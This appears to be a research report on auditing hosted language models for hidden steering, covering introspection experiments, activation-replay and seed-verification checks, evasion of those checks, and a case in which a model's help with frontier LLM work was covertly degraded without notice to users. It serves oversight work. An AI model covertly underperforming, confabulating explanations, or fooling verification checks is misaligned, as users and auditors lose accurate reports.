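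The auditor can check this by quantizing the clean copy in several common formats and asking each version the same questions. If no version's answers mention bridges noticeably more often than the 16-bit copy's do, rounding is very unlikely to be the cause. The host may still have quantized the model as well as steering or fine-tuning it. In that case, the quantized copy whose answers on unrelated subjects best match the host's is a better reference than the 16-bit copy, because it already includes much of the difference due to rounding.

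## Can a model report that it is being steered?

An auditor who can't see inside the host's system could ask the model whether something has interfered with it. The answer is useful only if it depends on the model's internal state. If a model steered towards the concept of a bridge has just put cable tension into a chilli recipe, it can tell from its own reply that something is wrong. The auditor can tell that from the reply too, so they have to ask at the start of a new conversation, before the model has mentioned a bridge.

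### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Most work on this question builds on an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words by the usual subtraction, using prompts such as "Tell me about bread". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The vector was added to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

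The order matters because a bread vector makes any model more likely to say "bread". The vector has no obvious connection to the idea of having been injected, so it is harder to explain why a model would say "yes, I detect something".

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the vector at a suitable strength and at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without a vector, Lindsey found no false positives from the production Claude models.

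Lindsey also tested less interesting explanations for these reports. The vectors didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards "yes". Another prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it didn't have to say "yes" to talk about the injected concept. It still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then they produced reports in only 9 of 100 trials.

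Describing the experiment in the prompt helped the model a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said "yes" in 42% of steered trials and 20% of unsteered ones. Just 2 of the 50 steered replies suggested that the model had noticed the vector itself.

Steering can also make a model defend odd output. Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" out of context, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The host's model might defend its remark about cable tension in the same way, so a confident explanation isn't evidence against steering.

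### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the cause of these reports inside open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. They found that some features in the later layers, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no". Other features, just after the layer where the vector is added, respond to disturbances and suppress the gates. When the researchers set the gates back to their unsteered values during steered runs, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

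Detection rates varied widely across the 500 concepts tested. Gemma detected the vector for "trees" in 97% of trials and the one for "monuments" in none. An average rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model would detect a bridge vector.

A model can also answer "no" because of how its developer trained it to talk about itself. Before such training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The finished model had no false positives but missed many real injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. A single trained bias vector raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives.

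Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between a model's internal state and its answer. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The model could rely only on stored results from the earlier text. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without steering and 0.3% with it, so the model would almost always have answered no. They then applied the readout to intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. Near layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after steering, but it dropped sharply in the last few layers.

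Some of this signal reached the answer when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added two texts to the prompt, the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

An outside auditor could send the same document without internal access. But the document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Steering also changed Qwen's answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on some factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so some of the increase in "yes" answers might come from general uncertainty. The auditor should first try the document on the clean copy, with and without a bridge vector.

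### Noticing something odd and knowing its cause

A model might notice that something is unusual without being able to tell that steering caused it. Lindsey's main experiment can't separate noticing something unusual from identifying steering, because the only unusual trials were the steered ones.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that replaced the vector with a long prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every response. The prompt is similar to the hidden one that the auditor suspects in the bridge case, but it is much less subtle and appears in the user's message. In one version, the model could report only an injected thought or nothing unusual. In another, it could also report a manipulated prompt.

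| Model | What the researchers did | Model reported an injection | Model reported a prompt | Model reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Added a vector | 10.9% | not offered | 86.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Added the prompt | 48.5% | not offered | 51.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Neither | 0% | not offered | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Added a vector | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Added the prompt | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |
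| Llama-3.1-70B | Neither | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often after the prompt as after a real injection. The choice of layer may partly explain its low rate for real injections. Singh and colleagues got their best result at layer 8, while Macar and colleagues used layer 37 and got about 40% on the same task. But even at 40%, a "yes" wouldn't be evidence for steering over the prompt.

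Llama's answers are slightly more informative. It reported an injection 2.3 times as often after being steered with a vector as after being given the prompt, but when steered, it named the prompt as the cause almost as often as an injection. When the question was worded differently, it performed near chance and mostly chose "injection".

A single odd word in the input doesn't seem to cause false reports. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In one variant, they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with an out-of-place word such as "Bread". Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When a vector was injected, the word helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect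 that something is unusual but can't reliably tell what it is. When Qwen misidentified the concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

Lederman and Mahowald also asked steered models questions to which the answer was clearly "no". At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself. But at many other layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed this about itself. For small open models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole increase in "yes" answers to a general bias towards agreeing. An auditor who gets a "yes" about steering should therefore ask some absurd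 questions too.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, when they had actually injected a vector. With the explanatory document, Qwen was right 84% of the time about whether they had intervened, compared with 70% when they described the intervention correctly. A "yes" therefore doesn't confirm the cause named in the question. They didn't test a model that really had been fine-tuned this way. The host's model might also say that it is fond of bridges, but either an adapter or a vector could make it say so, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

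Models that accept images can also confuse an injected concept with something in the input. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B a picture and sometimes injected an unrelated concept. With a blank grey picture, it correctly reported the concept as an injected thought in 35% of trials. It made three false claims in 972 trials without an injection. But with one rewording of the prompt, it claimed an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures. For example, it reported the thought "temptation" when shown an apple. At a higher steering strength, it listed the injected concept as visible in the blank picture about half the time.

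Some researchers avoid the bias towards "yes" by applying a steering vector to one sentence in a list and asking the model which one it was. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine sentences and a very strong vector in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. The base version of OLMo 3 32B chose correctly 89.6% of the time. At an early stage of training, its answers were no better than chance (11.1%), yet a linear classifier could already identify the sentence from the model's activations with 98.3% accuracy. The classifier also beat chance on an untrained network. A strong vector evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model may not need any broad ability to inspect its own processing to find it. The test also wouldn't help in the bridge case if the host steers every token, because there would be no unsteered sentence for comparison.

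### Training a model to detect steering

Training can make detection far more reliable. *Steering Awareness* used LoRA adapters to train seven models on vectors for 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. None of the seven gave a false positive on clean inputs, though the two weakest detected at most half of the injections.

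This ability depends heavily on how the operator made the vector. Gemma 2 9B, which was trained on difference-of-means vectors, also detected 89% to 96% of vectors made by other methods when these pointed in nearly the same direction. But it detected only 1% to 9% of vectors from three methods that gave quite different directions, even though all the vectors had the same length. An operator who happened to use one of those three methods would probably escape detection.

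The training examples included vectors with matching or misleading prompts, random noise, and clean inputs. None used a prompt alone to push a concept, so high accuracy on clean inputs doesn't show that the detector can tell steering from a hidden prompt.

Training also damaged some of the models. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reducing the adapter's strength by a tenth recovered some of the loss and preserved the ability to detect steering. The trained models were also easier to steer into giving wrong answers, partly because they stayed coherent at steering strengths that made the original models incoherent.

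An outside auditor can't use such a detector on the host's service, because the detector is part of a model's weights and responds only to that model's own activations. The auditor could train one into the clean copy, but pasting the host's replies into that copy would transfer only the text, not the steering vector. The host would have to add the detector to its own model, which would change the model under audit, and the auditor would have to trust that the host had done so. A host willing to do that could let the auditor inspect its serving code instead.

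### How much an answer should change the auditor's mind

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the host is steering the model. The host's model detects steering as often as Opus 4.1 did, 20% of the time, and says "yes" without steering with probability f. By Bayes' rule, the probability of steering after a "yes" is

0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × f).

If the false positive rate f were exactly zero, a "yes" would prove steering. But even with no false positives in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The table uses 1% for most rows, including the trained detector.

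| Question or detector | "Yes" if steered | "Yes" if not steered | Chance of steering after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's main question | 20% | 1% | 51% | 4.1% |
| The same, with more false positives | 20% | 3% | 26% | 4.2% |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | 42% | 20% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Trained detector, familiar kind of vector | 95.5% | 1% | 83% | 0.2% |
| Trained detector, unfamiliar kind of vector | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |

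A "no" from an ordinary model barely lowers the estimated probability of steering, because the model would probably have said "no" even if the host were steering it. Asking ten times helps only if the answers are independent, in which case ten denials would reduce the probability to about 0.6%. But the host uses the same bridge vector each time. If the model never detects that vector, as Gemma never detected the one for monuments, ten denials are no more informative than one.

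The figures for "yes" are too optimistic for the bridge case. They assume that an unsteered model is an ordinary one, but the auditor already knows that the host's model is behaving strangely. Suppose the auditor gives a hidden prompt a 60% chance, steering 5%, and all other causes 35%. Take Gemma's rates from Singh and colleagues, with a 1% chance of "yes" for the other causes. After a "yes", the probability of steering is

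0.05 × 0.109 / (0.05 × 0.109 + 0.60 × 0.485 + 0.35 × 0.01) ≈ 1.8%.

After the model claims that it is being steered, the probability of steering falls and the probability of a hidden prompt rises sharply to 97%. With the 40% detection rate that Macar and colleagues measured, the probability of steering would be about 6%, close to its starting value. A subtler hidden prompt might produce fewer false reports, but nobody appears to have measured this. The host could also instruct the model to deny steering or to admit to it.

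These rates are only a rough guide to another model, and they give little reason to believe a chatbot when it tells a user that it is being steered. In the bridge case, the auditor can measure better rates by asking prompted, fine-tuned and steered versions of the clean copy the same question many times. If the prompted and steered versions say "yes" equally often, the answer from the host's model won't help the auditor choose between those two causes.

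## What does access to the model's internals settle?

Asking a model whether someone is steering it gives poor evidence, but an auditor who can inspect the running system can look for the steering vector directly. If the host in the bridge case grants full internal access, the auditor can nearly always find the cause.

### Four checks in order

The auditor first asks about the free afternoon through the public service and captures the exact list of tokens that reaches the model. A prompt template from the host's settings isn't enough, because the service may add search results, tool descriptions or a date to it. If the list contains an instruction about bridges, the auditor gives the same list to the clean copy. If the clean copy then mentions bridges as often as the host's model does, the input explains the behaviour.

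The auditor can next check the weights with a cryptographic hash, which is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash. Matching hashes show that the host has the published weights. A mismatch proves much less, because Messenger (2026) points out in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that hashes also fail to match when an honest copy has been quantized or converted to another format. The auditor can convert the clean copy with the same tool and settings and compare the hashes again. They should also check for adapters stored in separate files, and confirm that the server answering customers loaded the files they hashed.

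The auditor then replays a fixed text. They take a reply that the host's model has already written and run the complete token list, prompt and reply together, through both the served system and the clean copy. If each model wrote its own reply, the texts would soon differ, and so would all the later activations. At every layer ℓ and token position i, the auditor records the difference between the two residual streams,

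D(ℓ, i) = h_served(ℓ, i) − h_clean(ℓ, i),

and compares its length with a noise floor. Running the clean copy twice, on different hardware and with different batch sizes, gives that floor.

The last check is to find the lowest layer at which D exceeds the noise. Each layer computes its output from the layers below it, so a change at one layer can affect only that layer and the layers above. The lowest layer with a difference is therefore the lowest one at which the host changed something.

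| Cause | Weights | Where the activations first differ | Form of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt or retrieved documents | Match | Nowhere, if the clean copy gets the same full input | None |
| Fine-tuning | Differ | Lowest altered layer | Usually varies with the text |
| Quantization | Match after the same rounding | Lowest rounded layer | Small, with no link to any topic |
| Steering by addition | Match | Steered layer | The same vector at every steered token |
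| Steering by clamping | Match | Clamped layer | Always along one line, shorter where the topic is already present |
| Logit bias | Match | Nowhere | Only the logits of the listed tokens change |
| Decoding parameters | Match | Nowhere | The logits agree, but the server draws tokens differently |

A steering vector produces the same constant difference whether the serving code adds it or it is written into the weights, and narrow fine-tuning can leave a nearly constant difference too. The weights check has to come before the replay because only the weights can distinguish these three cases.

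The replay will miss real steering if the auditor copies the host's weights and runs them in their own software, because the code that adds the vector stays on the host's server. A replay on the host's server could also miss it, because the code may add the vector only while the server generates new tokens, and not while it processes a finished text. The steered version of vLLM described earlier lost its steering in a similar way whenever the engine recomputed its stored results. The auditor should therefore also have the server record its activations while it generates a reply, and compare them with the clean copy's activations on the same tokens.

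### A verdict on the bridge model

Suppose the checks turn out as follows, with invented numbers. The hosted model has 32 layers. The assembled prompt contains the user's question, a few markers and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The hashes of the host's files don't match the published ones, but the host says it serves an 8-bit version, and the auditor's own 8-bit conversion gives the same hashes as the host's files. The auditor uses this conversion as the reference from then on.

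They replay 40 replies. Up to layer 19, the difference vector D is about 0.5% as long as the residual stream, the same as between two runs of the reference. At layer 20, it jumps to 8% at every token, including those in the chilli recipe and the tax advice. D has almost the same length and direction at every token in that layer, but it begins to vary with the text in the layers above.

The cause here is steering by addition. A hidden prompt would have appeared in the token list, fine-tuning would have changed the hashes of the weights, and clamping would have changed the activations less in passages that were already about bridges.

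The auditor still has to show that the vector causes the fixation. They average D over all tokens at layer 20, add the result to the same layer of the reference, and ask 200 new questions. Bridges appear in 61% of the answers, compared with 60% for the hosted model. When the host switches off the function that adds the vector, the hosted model's figure falls to 1%. If the vector had reproduced only half of the effect, the auditor would also have had to look for another cause, because a host can combine steering with a logit bias.

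Averaging also makes the check very sensitive. If the noise at different tokens is independent and has no preferred direction, averaging over n tokens shrinks it by a factor of √n. Over 10,000 tokens, noise of 0.5% falls to 0.005%, so the auditor could find a constant vector far too weak to detect at any single token. Such a vector might have no visible effect on the replies. Rounding also adds a small constant shift, which is one reason to use a reference with the same quantization.

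### Could any prompt have produced these activations?

If a host shows the auditor the model's activations but keeps the prompt secret, the auditor can't give the clean copy the same input, so a difference in activations might come from the hidden prompt. It would then help to know whether any prompt could produce the observed activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt can produce the same activations as steering.

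A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces one point in a space with perhaps 4,096 dimensions, and no prompt reaches the space between these points. Steering moves a point by λv, and the new point is very unlikely to match exactly one that another prompt produces.

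To make this precise, take a steered prompt s and any candidate prompt s′, and define

g = ‖h(s′) − (h(s) + λv)‖².

This squared distance is zero only if the candidate's natural activation equals the steered one exactly. If the model uses smooth functions such as GELU, g is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means a power series gives its exact value near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − 3x + 2 is zero only at 1 and 2, so a number drawn at random between 0 and 10 has zero probability of being either.

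So one setting of the weights for which g isn't zero is enough. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. In one, nearly all weights are zero, so the model just passes on a vector for each token's position, and the vectors for the two positions point in different directions. Randomly initialised weights therefore give a match with probability zero for any given pair of prompts. Since there are only finitely many pairs, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

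The proof also has to cover trained models and steering vectors that aren't random. For training, it relies on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations and that this remains true after a finite number of training steps. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to steered activations. A difference-of-means vector needs a separate argument because it depends on the same weights as the activations. For this case, they show that g is still real-analytic and construct new weights for which it isn't zero. The argument requires mild assumptions about the prompts used to build the vector, for instance that they don't all have the same length. A third theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

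### Trying to turn activations back into prompts

Mishra and colleagues also tested the claim on three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that stops a model refusing harmful requests and another that gives it an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They then tried to recover each prompt from the activations with an algorithm called SipIt. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position.

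SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations on all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers forced it to take the nearest token, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering. By this measure, a chilli question steered towards bridges would still look more like the chilli question than a question about bridges.

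SipIt assumes that the unknown prompt is as long as the original, so it doesn't cover the case that matters most to the auditor, a hidden instruction placed before the user's text. A further experiment partly fills this gap by putting up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the question. With 32 or more, the Llama model began to comply, much as it did under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, and were closest with no examples at all. Prompt optimisation also failed to reproduce the steered activations. Even when the Llama model copied a steered reply word for word, its activations at those words didn't match the steered ones.

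These searches cover only a tiny part of the space of prompts, so the case against an exact match depends on the proof, which has limits that matter to an auditor.

Mishra and colleagues' theorem concerns activations, not outputs. Different internal states can give nearly the same next-token probabilities, and very different interventions can give the same visible result. For example, when they made Llama-3.1-8B begin its reply with the word "Here", the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 40% to 98%, while steering raised it to 100%. Someone who sees only the replies therefore can't use the theorem to rule out a prompt as the cause. The theorem also doesn't contradict Bigelow and colleagues' finding that examples in a prompt and steering vectors can shift a model's answers in equivalent ways, although Mishra and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two.

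The proof also leaves open whether some prompt comes very close to the steered state. An auditor has to answer that question in practice, because batching noise keeps even the right prompt from reproducing an activation exactly. When Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt in batches, they counted a token as a match if its distance was roughly ten times smaller than the next-best token's. The proof doesn't cover quantized models either. They store numbers with few bits, so they have only finitely many possible activations, and collisions no longer have probability zero. Experiments on a 4-bit version of the Llama model gave the same results, which is reassuring but doesn't extend the proof to quantized models.

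The theorem also doesn't separate steering from fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model's activations would presumably not match those that any prompt produces in the original model either. If the activations clearly fail to match, the auditor can conclude that the input alone doesn't explain them, but still needs the weights to narrow down the cause.

### Prompts push unevenly, constant vectors don't

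In practice, the shape of the difference in activations is more useful to look for than an exact match. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes the activations at each token. They let a model write a reply with an instruction in its prompt, ran the same reply through the model without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

A prompt telling Llama-3.2-3B to flatter the user had a strong effect at some tokens and a barely noticeable one at others. The effect tended to be strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery. Some layers contributed almost nothing except on the first few tokens of the question. Other traits and models gave similarly uneven patterns, which the usual steering methods lack.

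In the bridge case, a hidden prompt should therefore change the activations a lot where the reply is about to suggest an activity, and very little in the middle of "preheat the oven". A constant steering vector adds the same change at both places. If the auditor can see the activations but not the prompt, a difference that is about the same size at every token, in the lowest layer where any difference appears, is good evidence against a prompt.

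The difference between steering and prompting shrinks in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each steering method's effect was from the prompt's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect imitation and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. Constant steering at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, so the steered model resembled a prompted one less than the unsteered model did. In later layers the score fell below 1. At layer 26, ten layers after the vector was added, the effect's pattern across tokens had begun to resemble the prompt's. The later layers apparently redistribute the effect to the tokens where a prompt would have produced it. An auditor who receives only the final layer's activations could therefore mistake steering for a prompt.

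An uneven profile proves little, because a host can imitate one with Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token steering method. When applied at all layers, the method matched the prompt's effect from layer 10 upwards more closely than differently worded prompts for the same trait matched one another. But at each layer it can add only multiples of one fixed vector, and a prompt's effect isn't limited in this way. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the method's activations closer to the prompt's, which suggests that a single direction can't capture what those prompts do. So if the activation differences at the lowest affected layer all lie along one line, steering remains plausible even when their lengths vary. If they point in many directions, a prompt or altered weights are more likely.

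### What the vector doesn't reveal

With full access, the auditor has the host's steering vector as a list of numbers, but still doesn't know what the host wanted the vector to do.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* explains part of the difficulty. For weak steering, the logits change approximately in a straight line,

z ≈ z₀ + λJv,

where the matrix J describes how the logits respond to small changes at the steered layer. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the logits. A model that ignores many directions at a layer has many such vectors, so the direction of a vector isn't a reliable guide to its purpose.

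The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Two standard ways of building a vector for the same trait produced vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects on the trait differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

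These results don't show complete equivalence. The proof holds only under the straight-line approximation, and J changes from one prompt to the next, so v₀ would have to leave the output unchanged on every prompt. On Qwen, adding one of the random vectors moved the logits about as far as the steering itself had (118 and 113 for truthfulness). The two steered models were equally truthful by a classifier's measure, but their outputs differed, so an auditor with access to log-probabilities could probably have told them apart.

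The auditor can measure what the vector does by adding it to the clean copy at several strengths and asking about many subjects, but these tests don't show what the host intended. Someone may have wanted a model that promotes bridges. Or the host may have wanted more concrete suggestions for leisure and built the vector from city guides without noticing how many bridges they contained. Either aim could produce the same vector. If the vector exactly equals the direction of a labelled feature in a published autoencoder, the host almost certainly chose it for its label. Otherwise, the best evidence of intent is the set of prompts the host used to make the vector and any notes its engineers made at the time.

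### Checking a reply against the random seed

Most hosts won't give outsiders access to their servers, but some might agree to reveal a little more than the model's text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods for this.

The first needs only the reply and the random seed that the server used to draw it. Many serving engines choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total:

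token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T·gᵢ.

The seed determines every random number gᵢ, so an auditor with the clean copy can work out which token an honest server should have drawn. Suppose the clean copy's logits are 2.0 for "ferry" and 1.4 for "bridge", the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1 and 0.4. Adding these to the logits gives 2.1 and 1.8, so the server should have written "ferry". If the reply has "bridge", the auditor records a margin of 0.3. Rounding can cause an occasional small margin, but not frequent or large ones.

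Rerunning the model on a finished reply with the host's random seeds removes nearly all of the sampling noise that limits ordinary tests of text. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest servers and the checker, and 4-bit quantization was almost perfectly detectable within 300 tokens. Subtler faults, such as storing the model's cached results in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On Qwen3-30B, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect when the honest servers ran on different hardware. The check takes fairly little computing time because a model often reads a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one. If a host won't share its seeds, the auditor can ask for replies at temperature zero, where the random numbers have no effect.

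Karvonen and colleagues tested quantization, wrong temperatures, wrong seeds and sampling bugs, but not steering. A steering vector that puts cables into a chilli recipe should produce large margins. A hidden prompt would too, because the auditor would be running the clean copy without that prompt. The margins can identify a simple logit bias, however. If the host adds 2 to the logit of "bridge", every mismatch will be the server writing "bridge" instead of another word, and no margin will exceed 2, apart from rounding error. Steering would also cause mismatches on many other words.

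In the second method, the host sends a compressed version of its activations with the reply. It compresses them by multiplying them by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps eight while roughly preserving distances. The auditor multiplies the clean copy's activations by the same matrix and compares the two results. This method detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens.

A host that steers could pass a check of the compressed activations. It could write the reply with the vector switched on, run the finished reply through the unsteered model, and send the activations from that second run. This would work because the activations show only what internal states the genuine model has when it reads the text, not that it wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues answer that the second run takes as much computation as honest service would, which removes the incentive to use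 a cheaper model. That deters a host that quantizes to save money, but not one that steers for some other reason. Checking the seed as well would catch this, because the steered tokens wouldn't match the ones the unsteered model should have drawn.

If an honest host sent compressed activations from every layer, an outside auditor could make the layer-by-layer comparison without on-site access. A constant vector would remain constant after compression, so it would show up as the same few numbers at every token in the data from one layer. *DiFR* doesn't test this.

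Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee but is too slow to be practical. With a zero-knowledge proof, a host could prove that it had run exactly the agreed computation without revealing its weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, or about six days for a 200-token reply. Hardware attestation, in which a secure chip signs a record of the software that a server has loaded, takes less computation. To detect steering, the record would have to cover the weights, the serving code and any file from which that code reads a vector.

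### Scanning for altered safety training

Messenger built a tool that inspects activations for signs of missing or altered safety training, without comparing them token by token. It runs pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through a model, such as a question about building a bomb and one about building a birdhouse, and measures how far apart the two groups' activations are. Safety training usually separates them clearly.

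The scan put 10 of 14 model configurations in the correct category (71%). With so few models, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. Two of the four errors are debatable. In one, the scan flagged a Mistral model that was marketed as an ordinary assistant but complied with 95% of harmful requests.

The other two errors are real misses. One was a Gemma model whose refusals someone had removed. It complied with every harmful request, but its groups were almost as far apart as the original's. Messenger counts it as caught by a further test, which compares the direction between the groups with that of a clean copy. But the similarity at the chosen layer was 0.83, too high to raise an alarm under the stated cut-off of 0.8. The other was a fine-tuned Llama called DarkIdol, which complied with 97% of requests. Neither test could detect the change because the distance and direction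 between its groups remained intact.

The scan tolerates quantization much better than a hash does. Reducing a Llama model to 4 bits changed the measured distance by at most 4.4%. But the scan would be little use in the bridge case. Messenger excludes attacks that leave the weights unchanged, and the scan would miss a constant vector even if someone ran it on the live service. Steering adds λv to the activations of both groups, so λv cancels when the scan subtracts one group's average from the other's, and the distance between the groups at the steered layer doesn't change. λv doesn't cancel in a direct comparison with the clean copy.

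### Evaluators inside the companies

For a closed model, all of these checks require the company's consent, and only the company has the reference weights. Since October 2026, two companies have given outside evaluators desks and internal accounts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This access may include the software that serves customers, but neither description is specific enough to tell.

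Reports differ on how much of the models' design METR may see. CNA lists certain architecture details among the material Anthropic can remove from METR's publications, while NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes model architecture as off limits. An evaluator who can see the architecture but not publish it could still search for steering with a layer-by-layer comparison and report the result, but one who can't see it would struggle to run the comparison.

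A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. "Source code" could include the code that serves the model, though the list doesn't name it.

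None of the assessors' tasks involves checking that the service customers use runs an approved checkpoint with nothing added. OpenAI says that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in the internals of models, will analyse training runs. An evaluator who had examined only the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet would have found no sign of the steering that produced Golden Gate Claude.

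Critics consider the OpenAI arrangement too narrow overall. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

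The publication rules make access to the code even more important. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an engineer told Apollo that a steering vector was running in the public service and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would need the serving code, or activations from the live system, before it could publish that.

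## What happened when users suspected hidden changes in commercial models?

Customers who suspect a hidden change in a commercial model can't inspect the company's servers, so they have to rely on the model's replies, their own records and whatever the company publishes. In the most direct case so far, users learned of a hidden change from the company's own documentation.

### The limits on Claude Fable 5

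On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card (a developer's report on its safety tests of a model). The original text, quoted by Willison, announced limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as help with building pretraining pipelines or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and users would get no notice. The card listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (small adapters such as LoRA) as methods. By contrast, Fable 5 openly handed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Anthropic expected the limits on LLM development requests to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

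A hidden prompt, a steering vector and an adapter are the three causes hardest for an outsider to tell apart. The card introduced them with "such as", so it didn't specify which of them Anthropic used. The revised version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), says that the initial safeguards involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could also mean any of the three.

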